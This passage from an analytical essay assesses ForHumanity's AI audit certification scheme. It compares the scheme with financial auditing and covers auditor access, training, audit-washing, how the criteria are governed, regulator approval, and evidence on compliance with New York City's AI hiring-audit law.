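The claim that Enron was an outlier is harder to test. Most audits end without a scandal, but that can mean either that the accounts were sound or that nobody noticed the errors. To measure how often audits work, someone would have to re-examine a sample of them.

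Besides separating auditing from consulting, Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, and required the lead partner on each audit to rotate. Raji and colleagues cite research in which auditors subject to the board's inspections did better work than those it could not inspect, who mostly audited foreign companies. American regulators can fine financial auditors or bar them from the industry for breaking the independence rules. ForHumanity carries out inspections like the board's, but its authority comes from licence agreements that firms sign voluntarily.

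Legal scholars who also compare AI audits with financial audits tend to stress this point. Farley and Lansang (2025) use the comparison to argue for compulsory AI audits by professionals, under established standards and government oversight. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) similarly argues that AI auditing needs to copy how other industries govern their auditors as well as how they audit.

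The history of financial auditing gives Carrier some support. Goodman and Trehu (2022), in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, recount that England required company audits in the mid-19th century, before auditors had uniform standards, qualifications or an organised profession. American accountants began to regulate themselves around 1900, and independent audits became standard in the financial markets only after the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. A private body can therefore usefully write standards and train people before the law requires audits. But this history gives much stronger support to the compulsory, publicly supervised system Carrier wants than to voluntary audits without that supervision.

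### Access and legal protection

Raji and colleagues consider limited access to data and systems the greatest weakness in AI auditing. Uninvited researchers have received legal threats. Facebook, for example, sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University academics who were studying its advertising. Auditors hired by a company may also have limited access. When HireVue commissioned an audit of its hiring software, the auditors reviewed the documentation for one assessment and did not independently evaluate the data or models.

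Raji and colleagues propose that vetted auditors get controlled access to the systems they examine. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology already tests facial recognition programs this way, through an interface that lets companies keep their models private. Raji and colleagues also want professional standards to limit auditors' legal liability, and they want auditors who sell a company's secrets or misuse its data to lose their credentials. They would open accreditation to journalists, law firms and public interest groups.

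ForHumanity relies on a contract to give auditors access. The audited organisation promises to disclose every component that the certificate will cover, and the auditor can withhold the certificate if the evidence is insufficient. This should work reasonably well for a willing client, but it doesn't help an outsider investigating a company that has refused an audit. Only lawmakers could give that outsider legal protection.

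The client also knows what to prepare, since the certification plan lists the expected documents and schedules any physical tests. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients rated the wards cleaner during inspection periods. Research on nursing homes found that surprise visits gave better information about the quality of care, while announced visits might be better for spotting organisational problems. ForHumanity's audits mostly examine organisations, so advance notice may weaken them less than it would a test of the AI system's behaviour. A few unannounced checks on logs or live systems would still make it harder for the client to tidy up beforehand.

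### Training and the shortage of auditors

ForHumanity teaches its courses online. Each recorded lecture comes with a quiz, usually of 10 questions, which candidates must pass before the final exam. Certified auditors must keep up with changes in the law and the criteria. The 2023 manual doesn't require a degree or practical experience, though ForHumanity suggests it may eventually ask for degrees and a period of work with an existing auditor.

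Training probably helps auditors. Raji and colleagues cite research in which better-trained teams found significantly more violations at suppliers. In another study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. A written exam can test whether a candidate knows the rules, but not whether two auditors would reach the same verdict on the same evidence. ForHumanity could test this by giving several of its auditors the same file and comparing their decisions. Supervised practice seems especially important because BABL AI's staff found that auditors learn to judge evidence largely on the job.

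Lawmakers are asking for AI auditors faster than anyone is training them. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, published in Transformer, Irwin (2026) reported that too few people have the skills to audit the developers of the most advanced models. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". Irwin was writing about this specialised field, not ForHumanity, so the article does not show a shortage of ForHumanity auditors.

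ForHumanity could relieve part of the shortage, depending on what auditors must do by law. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires auditors to check whether developers keep their own safety promises. ForHumanity teaches a similar task, comparing an organisation's conduct with written requirements. A Massachusetts bill, still before the legislature in November, would add independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. Those evaluations need people who can test a powerful model, a skill that a course on audit criteria does not teach.

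Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Desai similarly argues that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. Desai's firm sells assurance, but the point is sound. A ForHumanity Certified Auditor could lead the review of an organisation's procedures and bring in a specialist to test the model.

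### Audit-washing and the public report

Goodman and Trehu warn the field as a whole about "audit-washing", in which a company uses an inadequate audit to claim credit for good behaviour. HireVue advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit, but critics questioned the auditors' independence and the audit's scope, and readers had to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the report. US regulators required Google to obtain outside assessments of its privacy programme. One suggested perfect compliance, although Google had lost several court rulings during the same period, including some that suggested it had broken wiretapping law.

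Goodman and Trehu want every audit to make clear who performed it, what it covered, why it took place and which standards it used. ForHumanity does better here than the voluntary audits they criticise, because its rules set the auditor's qualifications and the audit's target and criteria before the audit begins. The certified organisation must follow rules on displaying the certification mark and include a disclaimer stating the audit's scope. Misusing the mark can lead to a warning and eventually the loss of the certificate.

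ForHumanity's publication rules are weaker. The manual requires two versions of the certification report, a private one for the organisation and a public one "based upon Relevant Legal Framework requirements". It does not specify which details from the full report, such as the evidence or any deficiencies, must appear in the public version. If the law requires little disclosure, the public version could apparently be brief. Some criteria also require the organisation to publish particular documents, but it writes these itself.

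Publishing an audit does not force a company to act on it. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit, and the auditors published a scathing 89-page report in 2020, but the company said it would not make every change they wanted. A failed ForHumanity audit does have a definite consequence, because the organisation gets no certificate, but the public may never learn of the failure.

That secrecy matters more because clients choose their auditors. An organisation that receives a non-compliance letter from one certification body could try another, and the manual does not expressly require anyone to publish the letter. ForHumanity's licences let it ask for copies of reports, so it could notice the switch, but customers and job applicants could not.

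Raji and colleagues propose a registry that would hold every audit report and offer at least a summary to the public or to approved readers. Auditors have struggled to secure such disclosure one client at a time. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the auditing firm ORCAA, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that she cannot demand disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me". ForHumanity is in a better position because all its licensees sign the same terms. It could require each of them to register every completed audit, passed or failed, with a short public summary. Licensed firms could then not compete by promising secrecy, although a client that wanted it could still hire an unlicensed firm.

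## Who writes the rules and how widely they are used

ForHumanity can set terms for its licensees because it owns the criteria they use, which volunteers draft. Under its *Code of Conduct*, contributors donate their time, work and comments unless they have another contract, and ForHumanity licenses the results to auditors and advisers.

In his interview with AI Data & Analytics Network, from about 2024, Carrier described a group that turns the EU's AI Act into criteria. The group began meeting on 28 April 2021, a week after the European Commission proposed the Act, and spent two hours a week reading the text word by word and drafting criteria from it. Three years later it was still meeting, by then for three hours a week, and had spent more than 300 hours discussing the Act. Across all its schemes, ForHumanity had drafted more than 7,000 separate measures for controlling risk.

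ForHumanity counted more than 1,500 contributors in 2023. Carrier put the number at 2,200 in about 2024 and 2,500 in the Pondering AI interview, apparently from 2025. By July 2026 ForHumanity described a "pool" of more than 3,200. These figures show growing interest, but they do not measure how many people draft criteria. The number of regular drafters is probably much smaller, since someone who joined in 2021 and attended only one meeting might still be in the pool. ForHumanity's *UK GDPR*, the web page for its British data protection scheme, credits Carrier first, then a few other names and "et al."

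### Who has the final say

Carrier has more control over the criteria than the word "crowdsourced" suggests. He answers appeals against criteria and can exclude any contributor, as can the board. An excluded person may appeal to whichever of the two did not make the decision, but Carrier also chairs the board. Under a later passage in the code, the executive director decides "in consultation with" the board, which would leave no uninvolved party to hear the appeal.

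The listed grounds for exclusion are mostly ordinary, such as slurs, mockery, not giving way to others and failing to deliver promised work on time. They do not include disagreement with Carrier. The code does not specify who approves the final text of a criterion.

Donated work lets ForHumanity write rules without a corporate sponsor, although the organisation collects licence fees from firms that use them. Open drafting also allows specialists and people harmed by AI systems to object before a draft becomes a rule.

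The disadvantages are inferences from how ForHumanity works, not documented failures. Unpaid weekly meetings favour people with spare time or a professional interest in the outcome. Shea Brown, for example, was a Fellow while running a company that sells AI audits. Expertise is also likely to be uneven because the code requires no qualifications. A group may have several privacy lawyers but nobody who has built a hiring model.

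ForHumanity depends on Carrier, so it is unclear whether others could maintain its audit criteria if he left or the organisation closed. The licence for its 2026 procurement guidance allows others to share the text for non-commercial purposes but not to publish altered versions. If the audit criteria have similar terms, others would need permission to publish updated versions.

### Competing and outdated standards

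In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, David Manheim and colleagues argue that writing more audit standards can make matters worse. In their 2024 draft, they called creating such standards "actively harmful". In the version published in *AI & Society* in 2025, they say only that current approaches "can be" actively harmful. They criticise the whole field and do not discuss ForHumanity.

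They are concerned partly because many bodies publish inconsistent standards and nobody has the authority to declare one obsolete. This splits the effort and makes it harder for any method to become the norm. They also argue that a fixed standard cannot keep up with AI. In less than a year, ChatGPT received a new underlying model and the ability to handle images, so a standard that suited it at its launch in 2022 would have been "completely insufficient" by the end of 2023. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT linked several copies of a language model to carry out plans with many steps. No internal audit had tested for that risk, because developers assumed a model that only produced text could not do this.

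Manheim and colleagues also object that if compliance costs money, companies will try to get as close to a fixed numerical limit as they can without crossing it. An employer that had to reach an impact ratio of 0.80 might stop there. That is a real drawback, but the employer would still have done more than one that documents a ratio of 0.70 and leaves it alone.

They propose a permanent standards board that would revise its guidance as AI changes and answer questions about new cases. Their examples include the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the American body Carrier also takes as a model. They would combine broad principles, such as openness about how a company trained its model, with detailed rules the board could change quickly.

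ForHumanity already does some of this. Its public audit manual is from 2023, but it has revised its UK data protection scheme up to version 2.6, and it plans to check its list of prohibited systems periodically against the laws of 12 jurisdictions.

ForHumanity lacks the authority to settle which standard applies. Manheim and colleagues want AI companies, auditors, regulators and international agencies to set up a board together, so that all of them have reason to follow it. ForHumanity wants regulators' approval, but it does not let companies bargain over the criteria, so companies have less reason to adopt them.

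Unless they are widely adopted, ForHumanity's criteria are one set among many. Even BABL AI, whose lead auditors trained with ForHumanity, uses its own criteria. Manheim and colleagues worry about this kind of fragmentation.

Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, were more hopeful about certification schemes. They reviewed seven programmes and proposals but did not assess ForHumanity's audit, which they mentioned only in a footnote with other schemes still under development. They advised schemes to emphasise criteria of lasting value, such as ethics training for developers, and to update technical criteria as AI changes. ForHumanity's emphasis on committees, training and records fits that advice.

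They also suggested regular reviews by an expert body, a research budget and a "sunset" clause that would end a scheme unless somebody updated it. ForHumanity could add a sunset clause to every scheme, which would partly answer Manheim and colleagues because abandoned standards would expire automatically.

### Waiting for regulators

Government approval would give ForHumanity's criteria some of the authority they lack. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes its approval procedure in *Certification schemes*. The ICO approves a scheme's criteria, and accredited certification bodies can then assess organisations and issue certificates.

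ForHumanity submitted its UK scheme to the ICO and still listed it as "in progress" in July 2026. That month, the A–H page of the ICO's register contained three approved schemes, none of them ForHumanity's. They covered disposing of IT equipment, checking people's ages and designing services for children. In April 2024, the I–O page had one scheme, for legal services, and the P–Z page had one for training providers. A scheme called "UK GDPR" would belong on the P–Z page, which may have changed since 2024. But ForHumanity would have had strong reason to announce an approval, so its "in progress" label is good evidence that it had not received one.

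The UK changed its data protection law in June 2025, and the ICO is reviewing the scheme approvals in its register. The approvals remain valid for now.

ForHumanity also submitted a GDPR scheme for AI systems to the European authorities. Around 2024, Carrier hoped for approval within six to twelve months and said it would be the first scheme of its kind in the world. He was still waiting at the time of the later Pondering AI interview. In the meantime, ForHumanity can't point to a regulator's approval when it approaches potential clients, though a slow review doesn't mean that the criteria are poor.

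Approval may not bring many clients anyway. Malta's government launched a voluntary certification programme for AI systems in summer 2020, with a dedicated regulator and accredited auditors. According to Cihon and colleagues, nobody had applied by spring 2021.

### Measures of uptake

| Measure | Figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | More than 3,200 (July 2026) | How many take part in drafting |
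| Trainees | More than 1,600 had joined the training centre (about 2024) | How many passed the exams and became certified auditors |
| Licensees | "Numerous groups" (about 2024) | How many there are, and how many perform audits |
| Government approval | UK scheme in progress (July 2026); European scheme under review (about 2025) | Whether approval would attract clients |
| Certificates | Carrier gave no figure (about 2024) | Whether any organisation had earned one |

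The number of certificates would be the best measure of whether organisations use the scheme, because people can join a mailing list or take a course without any audit. When AI Data & Analytics Network asked Carrier about "tangible results", he mentioned the European review, the licensees and the trainees, but no organisation that had passed an audit. The omission is weak evidence, since the interview was short and clients may want privacy, but a certified company would have been the obvious example to give.

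Carrier also said that some groups license ForHumanity's work to become compliant themselves. A company might therefore use the criteria to improve its own procedures without seeking a certificate. The number of certificates would not reflect that benefit, but outsiders would gain no assurance from this internal use.

### New York's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 gives some idea of how much demand for AI audits a legal requirement creates. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have each tool checked for bias every year by an independent auditor, to publish a summary of the results and to tell candidates about the tool. ForHumanity wrote a scheme for the law, but employers may use any independent auditor, so the evidence concerns demand for AI audits in general.

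Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, asked 155 Cornell University students to look for employers' audit reports and notices to candidates, as job applicants might. In autumn 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Most of the employers were chosen because they had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

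The low numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if a tool's output replaces human judgement, outweighs every other factor or overrules a conclusion that people reached in another way. Each employer decides whether its tool qualifies. Two employers could use the same software, but only one might need an audit. An employer without a published audit might have no such tool, might have decided its tool falls outside the law, or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell which is true. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

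The published results may also be unusually favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.80, but in a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several audit providers had clients who paid for an audit but decided not to publish it. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a low one could help someone sue the employer for discrimination.

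A longer search found more audits, but the general picture stayed the same. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting 44 reports, which covered 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applicants, although much of that software may fall outside the law.

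The city did little to make employers comply. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the main findings of that review, which came out in December 2025:

- The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same set and found at least 17 possible problems.
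- The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the department.
- The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so demand for audits may rise. Until that agreement, the law had created a much smaller market than one would expect from a compulsory audit. It also gave employers little reason to choose ForHumanity's approach. The law requires selection rates, impact ratios and a published summary, so an employer that only wants to comply need not also pay for an audit of its committees and procedure manuals.

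### Cost and corporate resistance

Carrier blames low demand on the technology industry's culture, which he told Pondering AI is "fighting this tooth and nail". He was speaking generally, not about New York. He said companies believe their own testers can do the job and treat fines as a cost of doing business. He said there is no evidence that regulation stifles innovation, but conceded that new controls might push a release from February to May. A three-month delay is a serious disadvantage for a company racing its competitors.

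He argued that breaking the law costs more than obeying it, citing as an example the $1.4 billion Meta agreed to pay Texas over biometric data. He was "100% certain" that compliance would have cost less and guessed that it might have cost about a hundredth as much. He admitted that he did not know how much Meta had earned from the practice.

The comparison leaves out the chance of getting caught. If compliance costs $140 million, a tenth of the fine, it saves money only if the company has more than a 10% chance of paying that fine. If it costs $14 million, a hundredth of the fine, the chance has to be above 1%. Any revenue the company would lose by complying raises both percentages. Carrier's argument therefore gets weaker as regulators catch a smaller share of violations.

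In New York, a company can be better off financially if it doesn't publish an audit. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year, but enforcement was weak and a discrimination case could cost far more. Wright and colleagues point out that a company's lawyers might reasonably conclude that publishing a bad result is riskier than not publishing. Compulsory audits need regulators who check that they take place, and employers may need some legal protection when they disclose a problem.

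Companies face other obstacles besides cost. Carrier told AI Data & Analytics Network that the "biggest hurdle" was convincing people to pay attention to the minute details of compliance. He expected some companies to be "paralyzed in fear" of the EU's rules, because the law is dense and many existing tools were not built to comply with it. Detailed criteria could help such companies see exactly what to do, but having thousands of controls to consider could also put them off. Cihon and colleagues warn that even companies that meet a scheme's criteria may stay away if the assessment is too burdensome.

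Although Carrier campaigns for compulsory audits, he told Pondering AI that customers are the "most robust" force for change, ahead of laws and lawsuits. He said organisations buying AI systems had begun to ask sellers about bias and data protection, and whether they could explain their models' decisions. Some sellers were seeking assurance before the law required it, because it helped them win business.

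Relying on institutional buyers seems more promising than relying on individual consumers, because a bank or hospital can make a certificate a condition of a contract. ForHumanity is trying to build demand from these buyers with procurement guidance that helps them set requirements sellers have to meet. For now, Carrier's account is the main evidence that the demand exists, and he has an interest in encouraging it.

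### Demand from new laws

Carrier expected most of the EU's AI Act to apply from August 2026. But the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gives ForHumanity more time to finish its criteria and seek approval, but it also gives companies less reason to prepare now. The Act, as passed in 2024, also lets the makers of most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, assess their own compliance, so many companies will not need an outside auditor even when the duties apply.

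Illinois comes closer to what Carrier wants. Its new law will require large developers of the most advanced AI to have independent audits every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits. But few companies build such models, and they may choose auditors who use criteria other than ForHumanity's. The law could help make independent AI audits normal practice without bringing ForHumanity many clients.
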